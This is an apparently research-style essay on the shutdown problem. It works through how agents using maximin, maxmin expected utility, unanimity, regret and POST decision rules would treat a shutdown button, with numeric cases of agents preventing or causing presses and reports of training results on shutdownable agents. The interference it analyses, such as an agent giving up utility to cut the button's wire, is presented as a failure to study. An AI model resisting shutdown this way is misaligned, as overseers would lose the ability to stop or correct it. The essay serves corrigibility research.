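Thornley's Second and Third Theorems assume that an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, mainly Completeness, Transitivity and Option Set Independence. The theorems do not depend on how the agent handles uncertainty, so they apply to an agent that reasons from the worst case unless its rule violates one of these conditions. Neither pure maximin nor maxmin expected utility violates any of them. The applications of the theorems to particular rules below are derived from the definitions, not taken from published results.

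### One score per option

Suppose an agent gives every option X a real-number score V(X) that depends on X alone and not on what else is available. Suppose it weakly prefers X to Y exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y). Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other, so the agent's preferences are complete. If V(X) ≥ V(Y) and V(Y) ≥ V(Z), then V(X) ≥ V(Z), so the preferences are transitive. Adding or removing a third option changes neither V(X) nor V(Y), so the preferences also satisfy Option Set Independence. These results hold whether the score is an average, a minimum or any other function of the option.

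Pure maximin scores an option by its lowest utility, and maxmin expected utility scores it by J, its lowest expected utility. Neither score depends on which other options are available, so both rules satisfy all three conditions. An exception would be an agent whose set of priors changed with the menu, for example because it treated the offer of an option as evidence about the world. The standard forms of the rules keep the set fixed.

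Thornley states the conditions for lotteries, whereas maxmin expected utility ranks acts. But the proof of the Second Theorem does not depend on what the options contain, so it also applies to acts. Both kinds of worst-case agent will therefore have many preferences about the button if they are discriminating enough to be useful. The fact-discovering agent must still prefer one trajectory to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs, because a trajectory involves no uncertainty for the agent to be pessimistic about.

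Pure maximin gives the agent fewer preferences between uncertain options. On the trajectory reading, a 99% chance of finding 5 facts is only as good as a 1% chance if the agent otherwise finds none. The agent sorts the infinitely many lotteries over the six short trajectories into only six levels, one for each possible worst case. It will often be indifferent between U and P for the same reason. This hardly solves the problem, because the indifference that makes the agent care less about the button also makes it care less about how well it does its job. Thornley considers making agents less discriminating and expects that this would make them much less useful.

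### Sure outcomes and uncertain manipulation

The Third Theorem involves only comparisons between trajectories. Each trajectory is a single sure outcome, so pure maximin values it at its own utility. Maxmin expected utility does too, because a sure outcome has the same expected utility under every prior. A patient enough agent following either rule would therefore give up 50 facts now to avoid a shutdown and find 101 at the next step, just as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would.

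But an agent deciding whether to interfere with its button is choosing whether to spend resources on an attempt that might fail, not choosing between two sure trajectories. Thornley is careful to write only that the theorem "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on manipulation. To conclude that the agent would actually spend them, we need an assumption about how it values an uncertain success, and the decision rules differ on this.

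Suppose the agent can either find 50 facts and then shut down, or give up those facts to try to stay on. The agent finds 101 facts if the attempt works and none if it fails.

- An expected utility maximiser makes the attempt if its chance of success is above about 0.495. If it thinks the chance is 0.65, it values the attempt at about 66 facts and goes ahead.
- A maxmin agent that puts the chance anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 values the attempt at 40.4 and takes the 50 facts. If the range is 0.6 to 0.9, it values the attempt at 60.6 and interferes.
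- A pure maximin agent, on the trajectory reading, values the attempt at 0 if there is any chance of failure.

So pessimism can stop an agent from acting on a preference that the Third Theorem implies it has. But the example favors this result, because the agent knows what will happen if it leaves the button alone. If it were unsure, the same pessimism could lead it to give something up to interfere with the button.

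### Imprecise beliefs without incomplete preferences

An agent with a set of priors can have complete preferences. When its priors disagree about which of two acts is better, whether it has a preference between them depends on how it handles the disagreement.

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a unanimity rule, under which the agent weakly prefers act f to act g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. If some priors favour f and others favour g, the agent has a preferential gap. Under the matching choice rule, maximality, the agent may choose any act unless it prefers another available one. Maxmin expected utility can start from the same set of priors, but it ranks each act by a single number, its minimum expected utility across the set, so it leaves no preferential gaps.

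The urn contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio. The agent puts the chance of red between 0.3 and 0.7, and winning has utility 1. The third bet in the table is the bet on red plus a bonus worth 0.01 whichever colour comes up.

| Bet | Expected utility if red has chance 0.3 | Expected utility if red has chance 0.7 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Black | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
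| Red plus 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

Neither agent has a preference between plain red and black. The maxmin agent is indifferent, so adding the bonus to red makes it prefer red. The unanimity agent still has a preferential gap after the bonus, because black remains better if the chance of red is 0.3. It would prefer red only if the bonus reached 0.4.

An agent can have the same kind of gap in its preferences about the shutdown button. Suppose P is worth 5 for certain, while U is worth 10 in one state and 0 in another, and the agent puts the chance of the good state between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected utility of U then ranges from 3 to 7. Some priors favour Prevent and others favour Cause, so under the unanimity rule the agent has no preference among Prevent, Leave and Cause, and maximality permits all three. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless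 it prefers something else. Such an agent would leave the button alone, provided it regards Leave as the status quo.

The conclusion of the Third Theorem still holds for an agent that follows the unanimity rule, even though the agent violates Completeness as Thornley states it. The proofs need Completeness only for trajectories, and all the priors agree about every pair of trajectories because a trajectory has the same utility in every state. The agent's gaps come from the priors' disagreement about the state, and it still has preferences in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

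### Other rules for ambiguity

Most of the other well-known rules also give each act one score. The last column of the table shows the value of the same bet on red, for one choice of each rule's settings. The four rules with a figure in that column all give a bet on the known urn a value of 0.5, so an agent using any of them could make Ellsberg's common choices.

| Rule | How it works | Completeness | Option Set Independence | Bet on red |
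|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz, or alpha-maxmin | Averages an act's lowest and highest expected utility, with a fixed weight on each | yes | yes | 0.40, with weight 0.75 on the lowest |
| Choquet expected utility | Gives events weights that need not add up to 1, and assigns the missing weight to the worse outcomes | yes | yes | 0.30, with weight 0.3 on each colour |
| Smooth ambiguity | Puts probabilities on the priors, and averages over them in a way that makes low expected utilities count for more | yes | yes | 0.48, averaging square roots, with chances of 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely |
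| Variational preferences | Takes the minimum over all priors after adding a penalty for implausible ones | yes | yes | 0.40, with penalty 2.5(q − 0.5)² for a chance q of red |
| Minimax regret | Scores an option by how far it could fall short of the best available option | yes, within a menu | no | depends on the menu |
| Unanimity and maximality | Prefers one act to another only if no prior disagrees | no | yes | no single value |

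Minimax regret differs from the other rules because an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. For example, suppose the chance of a press under Thornley's three actions is 0 for Prevent, 0.5 for Leave and 1 for Cause. In state A, the agent's work is going well, so U is worth 10 and P is worth 0. In state B, carrying on would damage the agent's own goals, so U is worth 0 and P is worth 8.

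| Action | Utility in A | Utility in B | Greatest regret without Cause | Greatest regret with Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 10 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Leave | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cause | 0 | 8 | n/a | 10 |

If the agent cannot cause a press, it chooses Prevent. If it can cause one, it switches to Leave, even though it never uses that ability. A designer who stopped this agent from pressing its own button would therefore give it a reason to stop anyone else from pressing it. With other numbers, the effect could reverse. Thornley says that utility indifference also violates Option Set Independence, and Soares and colleagues showed that this violation doesn't make an agent safe either.

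Regret doesn't change how the agent ranks trajectories either. Whatever the menu, the better of two sure outcomes has less regret in every state. So every rule in the table ranks trajectories by their utility, including the rules that violate one of Thornley's conditions. An agent has preferential gaps between trajectories only if its values are incomplete, and uncertain beliefs don't make them incomplete.

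### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes deliberately training agents to have such gaps. A POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it might have no preference between a short run with 4 facts and a long run with either 2 or 200. No improvement closes this gap, whereas a large enough bonus closes the one between the two urn bets.

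"Preference" here is shorthand for behaviour. The agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley favours this definition over one based on inertia, partly because some sets of options have no obvious status quo.

Choosing at random between staying on and shutting down sounds alarming, but outside simple environments an agent rarely gets to choose the exact length of its run. It chooses between lotteries in which many lengths are possible. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, implies a principle called Neutrality+: roughly, the agent maximises expected utility but ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. For two lotteries X and Y that give some chance to each of the same finite set of lengths, it prefers X to Y if

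Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where the sum runs over the lengths l, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the run has length l.

Suppose a short run is worth 3 and a long one 10, and the chance of a short run is 0.5 if the agent leaves the button alone (Leave). The agent can interfere to lower that chance to 0.1 (Prevent), but this lowers the value of either run by 1. An expected utility maximiser values Leave at 6.5 and Prevent at 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3, so it interferes. Under Neutrality+, Leave scores 3 + 10 = 13 and Prevent scores 2 + 9 = 11, so the agent leaves the button alone. If interfering didn't reduce the value of the runs, the two options would tie and the agent would have no preference, so the protection relies on interference reducing that value at least a little. Pure maximin discards all probabilities, whereas Neutrality+ discards only those of the run lengths, so the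 agent still weighs the odds of everything that might happen within a run.

### Tests in simple environments

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried out a way of training agents to satisfy POST. Their agents move around small grids collecting coins, and each grid has a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid many times in a row, without being able to remember how long its earlier runs were. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

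λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the current run length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most coin value it could collect in a run of that length.

With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, the multiplier in the third round is 0.9 for a length that the agent chose in both earlier rounds, and about 1.11 for a length it hasn't tried yet. The agent would earn more by alternating, but it can't remember which length it chose last, so its best option is to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy with the highest expected reward over two or more rounds chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible within each. Their simple agents learned to do both, and needed few extra rounds compared with agents that received the usual reward for coins.

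Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models. They trained networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. "Usefulness" is the fraction of the available coin value that an agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" measures how evenly it randomises between lengths, with 1 for an even split between two. Under two training algorithms, the networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 on usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality. They were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit. A language model choosing from written options scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

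These scores measure choices between runs of known length, whereas the case for safety depends on what agents do when length is uncertain and they can pay to influence it. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a later post by the same team, reports a test closer to this. Two language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred, and training cut the average probability that they would do so by about half. Qwen's average dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's, which started lower at 0.42, dropped to 0.23. Paying was the most likely choice on 59% and 53% of prompts before training, and on 1% and 0% afterwards. That is a big change in a setting unlike the training environment, but the probability of paying was still roughly a quarter, and an agent that fully satisfied Neutrality+ would never pay.

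### The cost in performance

An agent can have a perfect "usefulness" score and still collect less than it could have. In one of Cullen and colleagues' examples, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the delay button and reach a coin worth 4. An agent that always presses the button gets 4 and a perfectly neutral agent gets 3 on average, though both score perfectly on usefulness. Thorstad argues that this is a lot to give up for safety, because the loss grows without limit as the prize for a longer run grows. He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that they would be better off with the money whether or not they are jailed, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

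Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins is closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They don't use it because an agent could do well on that measure only by preferring longer runs, a preference they want to remove. The relative loss is also limited. With two run lengths, a neutral agent takes the better one half the time, so it gets at least half of what is available, although with ten lengths it might get only a tenth.

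More importantly, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ would not randomise like this when every option leaves some chance of every length of run. It would pursue its goals competently in whatever time it had. Thorstad's point still holds in a narrower form, since the agent wouldn't give up anything to extend its run, even if everyone involved wanted it to continue. How much that matters depends on how often a useful agent needs to protect its own operation, which can't be measured by tests with coins in a grid.

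### Whether the gaps would last

Another worry is that an agent might complete its preferences once it faces a series of choices. Suppose a POST agent has a short run with 4 facts. It has no preference between that and a long run with 2 facts, so it might swap. It also has no preference between the long run and a short run with 3 facts, so it might swap again and end up with a short run that has one fewer fact. An agent that foresees this might complete its preferences to avoid the loss, and the Second Theorem would then apply to it again. The unanimity rule has the same weakness, because the agent could swap the bet on red with its bonus for the bet on black, and then swap that for the bet on red without the bonus. A maxmin agent would refuse the first swap, because it values the bet on black at 0.30 and the bet on red with its bonus at 0.31.

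Thornley replies that the agent can keep its gaps and make a plan instead. After giving up the run with 4 facts, it can resolve not to accept the one with 3. Some philosophers consider this irrational because it makes the agent's preferences depend on past events. Thornley answers that designers only need agents to be able to make a plan and stick to it, and that agents clearly can.

This is a good reply to the claim that agents must fill in their preference gaps, but it doesn't show that further training would preserve those gaps. The plan also has the side effect that an agent that has turned down the short run with 4 facts will now reliably choose the long run over the short one with 3, just as if it preferred to stay on. This matters less if the agent's real choices are between lotteries that share the same possible lengths. Neutrality+ ranks those lotteries by a single sum, so Thornley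 says that POST agents have complete preferences once they are deployed. That leaves few gaps for a series of swaps to exploit.

### Gaps in human preferences

People's preferences can have gaps too, and a machine that learns from people can misread these gaps. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns what a human wants from the human's choices, then acts, does nothing, or defers to the human, who can switch it off. The human may care about more than one thing, so one option can be better in one respect and worse in another, with neither better overall. But people who supply preference data for language models usually have to choose one option even in such cases.

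Benavoli and colleagues show that a perfectly rational human looks to the robot like someone who makes random mistakes if the human has to pick an option and weighs two considerations slightly differently each time. In their model, a robot that is certain about such a human's utilities never does best by deferring. If the human can instead report that neither option is better, then neither acting nor doing nothing beats deferring. Scoring each option by the consideration it does worse on would lose this result, because it would rank options that the human doesn't rank.

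*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), by the same three researchers, also considers a human who can't tell two similar options apart. The robot then has two possible payoffs for deferring instead of one. Under a strict test, deferring is optimal if even the lower payoff is at least as good as anything the robot could get by itself. Under a looser test, only the higher payoff has to be that good. If deferring might be worth 4.8 or 5.2 and acting alone is worth 5, the robot defers under the looser test but not under the strict one. A robot that assumes the worst about deferring therefore defers in fewer cases.

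## Pure maximin and the shutdown button

On the trajectory reading, pure maximin scores an action by the worst trajectory that could follow it, however unlikely. In Thornley's model, Prevent, Leave and Cause usually differ only in how likely the button is to be pressed, so a pure maximin agent usually has no preference among them. It escapes the First Theorem, with some exceptions, but this doesn't determine what the agent does when it has no preference. The results about the button below follow from the definitions unless a published work is named.

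### Which condition fails

Pure maximin gives each option a single score, so it satisfies Option Set Independence and Transitivity. It can also satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, because that condition concerns what the agent cares about. A maximin agent's utility function, like any other agent's, need not depend on past attempts at interference.

Backward Induction also holds. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study a learning problem called Worst Path RL, in which an agent tries to maximise the lowest total reward it could possibly receive. The agent works backwards from the last step. If r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, the value of that action is

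Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the minimum of V(s′) over every situation s′ that could come next,

where V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′. The lowest of several minima is the lowest value overall, so this step-by-step calculation gives the same answer as looking for the worst complete path.

Pure maximin satisfies Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, then X and Y have the same worst case, m. The worst case of any mixture of X, Y and Z is then the lower of m and the worst case of Z, however the probability is divided between X and Y. So the agent is indifferent to moving probability from X to Y, as the condition requires.

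Pure maximin violates the remaining condition, Better Chances. Suppose U is worth 10 for certain and P is worth 0, so the agent prefers U to P. A lottery with a 90% chance of U and a 10% chance of P scores 0, and so does one with a 50% chance of each. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, but Better Chances requires it to prefer the first.

Easwaran (2026) makes the general point in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*: "classic maximin" is indifferent between any two gambles with the same minimum, and so violates stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of utility, it offers at least as high a chance of reaching that level. The 90% lottery dominates the 50% lottery, so a rule that respects dominance must prefer it.

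Pure maximin may fail to prefer a higher chance of the better thing, but it never prefers a lower one. Thorstad restates Better Chances in a weaker form, called Monotonicity, which requires only that a higher chance of something at least as good be at least as good. Pure maximin satisfies Monotonicity and the other five conditions, yet it doesn't reliably interfere. It is therefore a counterexample to the First Theorem as Thorstad states it, though not to the theorem Thornley proved.

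### When the agent interferes

Let m(U) and m(P) be the worst cases of U and P. Since f < g < h, g is never 0 or 1, so under Leave the button may or may not be pressed, and Leave scores the lower of m(U) and m(P). Prevent can score differently from Leave only if it rules out a press, and Cause only if it guarantees one.

| Case | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(U) higher, f above 0 | m(P) | m(P) | m(P) | none |
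| m(U) higher, f = 0 | m(U) | m(P) | m(P) | Prevent |
| m(P) higher, h below 1 | m(U) | m(U) | m(U) | none |
| m(P) higher, h = 1 | m(U) | m(U) | m(P) | Cause |
| m(U) = m(P) | same | same | same | none |

The agent will give up a lot of utility to eliminate a tiny chance of a press but, oddly, none to make a likely press unlikely. Suppose m(U) is 10, m(P) is 0, and interfering lowers the utility of every trajectory by c. If interfering would remove a one-in-a-million chance of a press, it raises the agent's score from 0 to 10 − c, so the agent will interfere whenever c is below 10, the whole gap between the two worst cases. If interfering would cut the chance of a press from 90% to 10%, it changes the score from 0 to −c, so the agent won't interfere for any positive c. An expected utility maximiser for whom U is worth exactly 10 and P exactly 0 would accept a c of up to 0.00001 in the first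 case and up to 8 in the second.

No real attempt to disable a button is certain to work, but f is the agent's own probability, and an agent can easily come to treat a rare failure as impossible and set f to 0. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) shows that the number of samples needed to learn the best worst-path policy grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the smallest non-zero probability of moving from one situation to another. This is because the learner has to find the worst thing that could happen next, which may be very rare. Suppose Prevent actually fails once in a thousand attempts, and the agent counts as possible only what it has seen. After 500 attempts, there is still a 61% chance that it has never seen a failure, in which case it treats f as 0 and strictly prefers Prevent.

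Any softening of the rule also widens the exception. Du and colleagues mainly study agents that score an action by its average over the worst part of the distribution, called conditional value at risk. Pure maximin is the limit as that part shrinks to nothing. Consider an agent that averages over the worst 5%, with U worth 10 and P worth 0. Any action with at least a 5% chance of a press scores 0. If Prevent lowers the chance to 1%, a fifth of the worst 5% consists of presses and the rest of U, so Prevent scores 8. The agent is indifferent about the button only if its best attempt at interference still leaves at least a 5% chance of a press, and a capable agent could probably get the chance lower than that.

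### Why ties are no assurance

Thornley's model doesn't predict which action an agent will choose when several tie. If two of three tied actions interfere with the button, an agent that picked at random would interfere two times out of three. If it saw twenty ways to interfere and one way to leave the button alone, it would interfere about 95% of the time. A habit left over from training could also break the tie, either toward interfering or toward leaving the button alone.

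Small side effects can break a tie too. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey points out that an AI system might benefit slightly from removing its shutdown button, because it could use the button's physical or computational resources for something else. Carey is discussing agents that utility indifference keeps exactly balanced, and notes that their choices are often undefined. A maximin agent is a little more stable, because a benefit affects its choice only if it improves the worst case. The tie remains if dismantling the button for parts improves only the best trajectories, but the agent dismantles the button if doing so adds 0.01 to every trajectory.

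The same feature weakens the ordinary deterrent to interference, the resources it uses up. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 whatever the agent did beforehand, and an attempt to block the press would reduce the value of staying on from 10 to 6. As long as the attempt could fail, the agent scores it at 0, the same as leaving the button alone. Its decision rule therefore permits the attempt, and it might give up 40% of the value of its work while hardly changing the odds of shutdown.

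A designer could make Leave the default whenever it ties for best. This default, which resembles the inertia that Bewley assumed for agents with preferential gaps, would protect against interference in the tied cases. But it is the weakest possible aversion to interference, since even a tiny improvement in the worst case would override it. The agent would also still have to recognise decoy buttons and misleading arguments as interference, which is one of Thornley's main worries about training an aversion directly.

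If the default does work, it's hard to see what maximin adds. An agent could compare worst cases first, then avoid interfering with the button, then maximise expected utility. Whenever the worst cases tie, it would leave the button alone and do its job. An agent that skipped the first step would do the same, and would also leave the button alone when interference brings certainty, so maximin can only make this design less safe.

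### Breaking ties by expected utility

Without a special rule about the button, the obvious tie-breaker is expected utility. The agent compares worst cases and, if they are equal, takes the action with the higher expected utility. This makes the agent much more useful, because it can now tell a good chance from a bad one, but it also brings back the interference with the button.

Suppose U is worth 1 or 3 with equal chance, P is worth 0 or 10 with equal chance, and f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The agent prefers U to P, because the worst case of U is 1 and the worst case of P is 0. Every action leaves some chance of getting 0, so the worst cases tie. The expected utilities of U and P are 2 and 5, so the actions score:

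- Prevent: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3
- Leave: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5
- Cause: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7

The agent chooses Cause, so it tries to bring about the press even though it would rather have U than P if it could pick one. This violates Better Chances more seriously than the failure above, and it also violates Thorstad's weaker condition, because the agent now prefers the option that makes its preferred outcome less likely.

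If f falls from 0.1 to 0, Prevent guarantees U, so its worst case rises to 1 and the agent chooses Prevent. If f is one in a billion, the agent goes back to Cause. It doesn't choose Leave in either case. So a change in the agent's beliefs too small to measure can determine whether it tries to stay on or tries to get itself switched off.

More generally, whenever f is above 0 and h is below 1, this agent does what an expected utility maximiser would do. It chooses Prevent if U has the higher expected utility and Cause if P does. For most goals, an agent expects to achieve more by running than by being off, so it usually chooses Prevent. With U worth 10 for certain and P worth 0, the three actions have the same worst case, but their expected utilities are 9, 5 and 1.

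Other tie-breaking rules do no better. Easwaran proposes a family of rules that put infinite weight on an option's worst outcome and finite weight on the others, so the others matter only when the worst outcomes are equal. One of them weights each outcome by R(a) − R(b), where a is the chance of doing at least that well, b is the chance of doing strictly better, and R(w) = −log(1 − w). This rule gives bad outcomes more weight than expected utility does. Another rule, leximin, compares the worst outcomes, then how likely they are, then the next-worst outcomes, and so on. The table applies each rule to the same example, with f back at 0.1.

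| Tie-breaker | Prevent | Leave | Cause | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | undetermined |
| Expected utility | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | Cause |
| Easwaran's weighting | 4.74 | 4.79 | 6.37 | Cause |
| Leximin (chance of getting 0) | 5% | 25% | 45% | Prevent |

Leximin is perhaps the most natural repair of maximin, since it keeps the exclusive concern with bad outcomes while taking their probability into account. But it fully restores Better Chances. Moving probability from Y to X changes the probability of each outcome in proportion to the difference between its probabilities under X and Y. The lowest utility level at which the two mixtures differ is therefore the lowest at which X and Y differ, and the comparison there goes the same way. Leximin also satisfies the other five conditions, so the First Theorem applies, and a leximin agent that prefers U to P always chooses Prevent.

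Breaking ties by expected utility also makes the agent's plans conflict with its later choices. Suppose it will get 0 if a coin lands tails, and if the coin lands heads it can take either a sure 1 or an even chance of 0 or 10. Before the toss, both plans have a worst case of 0, so the agent compares expected utilities and plans to gamble, which gives 2.5 rather than 0.5. After heads, the sure 1 has the better worst case, so the agent takes it. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to change its decision rule before the toss, which is undesirable in an agent with a shutdown button. Pure maximin doesn't have this problem. In Du and colleagues' model, one policy has the best worst case from every situation and at every step.

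### Ties and usefulness

An agent without a tie-breaker has to do its work while ignoring all probabilities. Whether it can depends on whether its actions can rule out disasters. Du and colleagues give the example of an unmanned helicopter that might suffer a sensing or control failure at any moment. If only some flight plans avoid a crash when the failure happens, a worst-case rule picks one of those, which is what people on the ground would want.

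Outside a limited model, few disasters can be ruled out. A fact-discovering agent might lose power before it finds anything, whatever it does. If that is possible, even its best plan scores 0, the same as doing nothing, and the agent is indifferent among nearly all its actions. It can still prefer actions that secure something at once, because a fact it is certain to find in the next minute counts even if the power fails an hour later. But most useful work makes good results more likely, which raises the score only if it also improves the worst case. *Replay For Safety* (2021) cites earlier work by Gaskett showing that the worst-case criterion is too pessimistic in some situations and can do more harm than good.

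This makes it hard to keep the agent's ties about the button while removing its other ties. In a small model where the agent can rule out disasters, it can do useful work. But it may also believe it can rule out a press, and then it strictly prefers Prevent if Prevent has the better worst case of U. In an open-ended world where it can't rule out anything, it has no preference about the button, but it also has no preference about many other things.

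A designer might try to keep f above 0 by adding a trigger that the agent can't reach and that switches the agent off at random, perhaps once in a billion steps. The agent would then never have a strict reason to choose Prevent. But if immediate shutdown were also the worst possible outcome, it would determine the score of every action, apart from whatever the agent could secure before the next step, so the agent would have no more reason to do its job than to prevent shutdown.

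This largely supports Thornley's remark that Better Chances seems like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty. An agent that sees no difference between a 90% and a 50% chance of success is not acting sensibly. Defenders of maximin can fairly answer that the rule was never meant for agents that have probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) presents it as a rule for complete ignorance, when the decision-maker has no information about the state of the world. Easwaran likewise finds it most natural for agents with no thoughts about probability. But an agent in Thornley's model has a probability for each possible result, so this answer concedes that pure maximin is the wrong rule for it.

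The remark is still slightly too strong. The agent that breaks ties by expected utility violates Better Chances in the example where it chooses Cause, but it always respects stochastic dominance. Easwaran reports that Christian Tarsney thinks this may be the only property all reasonable decision theories share. The agent can also do most jobs well. So an agent can violate Better Chances and still be fairly sensible, but one that violates it in this way interferes with the button almost as reliably as an expected utility maximiser.

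### Averaging the known chances

On the state reading, pure maximin takes known chances into account. The probabilities f, g and h are single numbers in Thornley's model, so the agent treats them as known chances that are the same in every state. Suppose that U and P are also unambiguous, with U worth 10 and P worth 0 in every state. Then each action has only one expected utility, which is also its lowest. If f, g and h are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, this is 9 for Prevent, 5 for Leave and 1 for Cause.

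Better Chances now holds. If V is the agent's score, raising the chance of getting X rather than Y from q to p changes the score by (p − q)(V(X) − V(Y)), which is positive exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. The other five conditions still hold, so the First Theorem applies and the agent reliably chooses Prevent. It would also give up as much as 8 units of utility to cut the chance of a press from 90% to 10%, like any expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. The agent ignores the odds again only if the states themselves determine whether someone presses the button, and it can't define the states that way while it assigns the press a definite probability.

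## Maxmin expected utility and the shutdown button

A maxmin expected utility agent uses whatever probabilities it has, so unlike pure maximin, it doesn't treat a likely press and an unlikely one alike. Its behavior toward the button depends on whether the chance of a press is ambiguous, the value of what follows is ambiguous, or neither is. Thornley's First Theorem assumes single-valued beliefs, so we have to restate it for acts before it can apply to this agent. The restated theorem and the worked cases below follow from the definitions, and only results with a named source are published.

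### Adapting the First Theorem

Let U and P be acts instead of lotteries, so that each can give a different lottery in each state. If the agent knows that an action leads to a press with chance x in every state, the action amounts to xP + (1 − x)U. The agent ranks actions by J, the lowest expected utility an action has across the agent's set of priors C.

Most of Thornley's conditions carry over easily. The agent's scores satisfy Option Set Independence and Transitivity, and Backward Induction only requires it to work out what each action leads to. (How its priors change as it learns is a separate problem, for the next section.)

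Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries fails, however, when the options being mixed are ambiguous. The agent with the unknown urn is indifferent between red and black but prefers an even mix of the two, so moving probability from one bet to the other changes the mixture's score. Thornley's proof uses this condition to show that the U that follows Prevent is as good as the U that follows Leave. A maxmin agent satisfies that step without the condition if the agent doesn't care about having tried to interfere, because two trajectories that differ only in the attempt then have the same utility. The three Us therefore have the same utility in every state, and replacing one with another inside a mixture leaves the score unchanged. The same is true of the three Ps.

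That leaves Better Chances, which holds in some cases and fails in others.

### Known press chances and a sure value for shutdown

Suppose the agent knows f, g and h, and being shut down has the same utility k in every state. This roughly fits an agent that cares only about its own discoveries, since shutdown fixes its total at whatever it has already found. P is then a constant act, and the mixing identity gives

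J(xP + (1 − x)U) = xk + (1 − x)J(U) = J(U) − x(J(U) − k).

If J(U) is greater than k, the score falls as x rises, so the agent prefers the action that makes a button press least likely and reliably chooses Prevent. If J(U) is less than k, the score rises with x and the agent reliably chooses Cause. Better Chances holds between U and P, and the First Theorem's conclusion follows.

The proof also works if U has the sure value and P is ambiguous, or if both are ambiguous but the same prior in C is worst for both. The second case arises, for example, when the main risk to the agent's goals is a disaster that would ruin them whether or not the agent was running.

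Ambiguity about U still affects how much the agent will give up to prevent a press. The most it will give up is (g − f)(J(U) − k). An expected utility maximiser with one of the priors in C would replace J(U) with its own estimate of U. That estimate is at least as high as J(U), so the maxmin agent will never give up more to stay on than the expected utility maximiser would.

But the same pessimism can make the agent seek its own shutdown. Suppose U is worth 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, the chance of the good state is between 0.3 and 0.7, and P is worth 4. An agent that uses the midpoint probability, 0.5, values U at 5 and tries to prevent the press. The maxmin agent uses 0.3 and values U at 3. With f, g and h at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it scores Prevent at 3.1, Leave at 3.5 and Cause at 3.9, so it tries to cause the press. Maxmin expected utility moves the point at which the agent switches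 from resisting a press to seeking one but, unlike Bewley's unanimity rule, it leaves no range of values where the agent has no preference.

### Ambiguous press chances

Now suppose that U is worth 100 and P is worth 0, both for certain, but the agent can only give a range of probabilities for a press. An action's expected utility is lowest at the highest probability in that range, so the agent scores each action at 100 × (1 − that probability).

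An agent with new operators might put the chance that they press the button, if it doesn't interfere, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. It knows that cutting a wire would lower the chance to 0.05. It scores each option by its worst case, which gives Leave 40 and Prevent 95, so it will give up as much as 55 units of utility to cut the wire. An agent that used the midpoint, 0.35, would give up at most 30.

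Or the agent might understand its operators well but be unsure whether interference would work. Suppose the chance of a press is 0.3 under Leave and anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 under Prevent, because the operators might notice the attempt and reach for the button. Leave now scores 70 and Prevent 50, so the agent leaves the button alone even if interfering would use no resources. The midpoint agent puts the chance of a press under Prevent at 0.275, scores Prevent at 72.5, and interferes.

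| What is ambiguous | Press chance, Leave | Press chance, Prevent | Maxmin scores (Leave, Prevent) | Midpoint scores (Leave, Prevent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The humans | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 | 40, 95 | 65, 95 |
| The interference | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 70, 50 | 70, 72.5 |
| Both | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 40, 50 | 65, 72.5 |

Ambiguity about the humans encourages manipulation, while ambiguity about whether manipulation works discourages it. The two effects don't simply cancel out, because only the top of each range matters.

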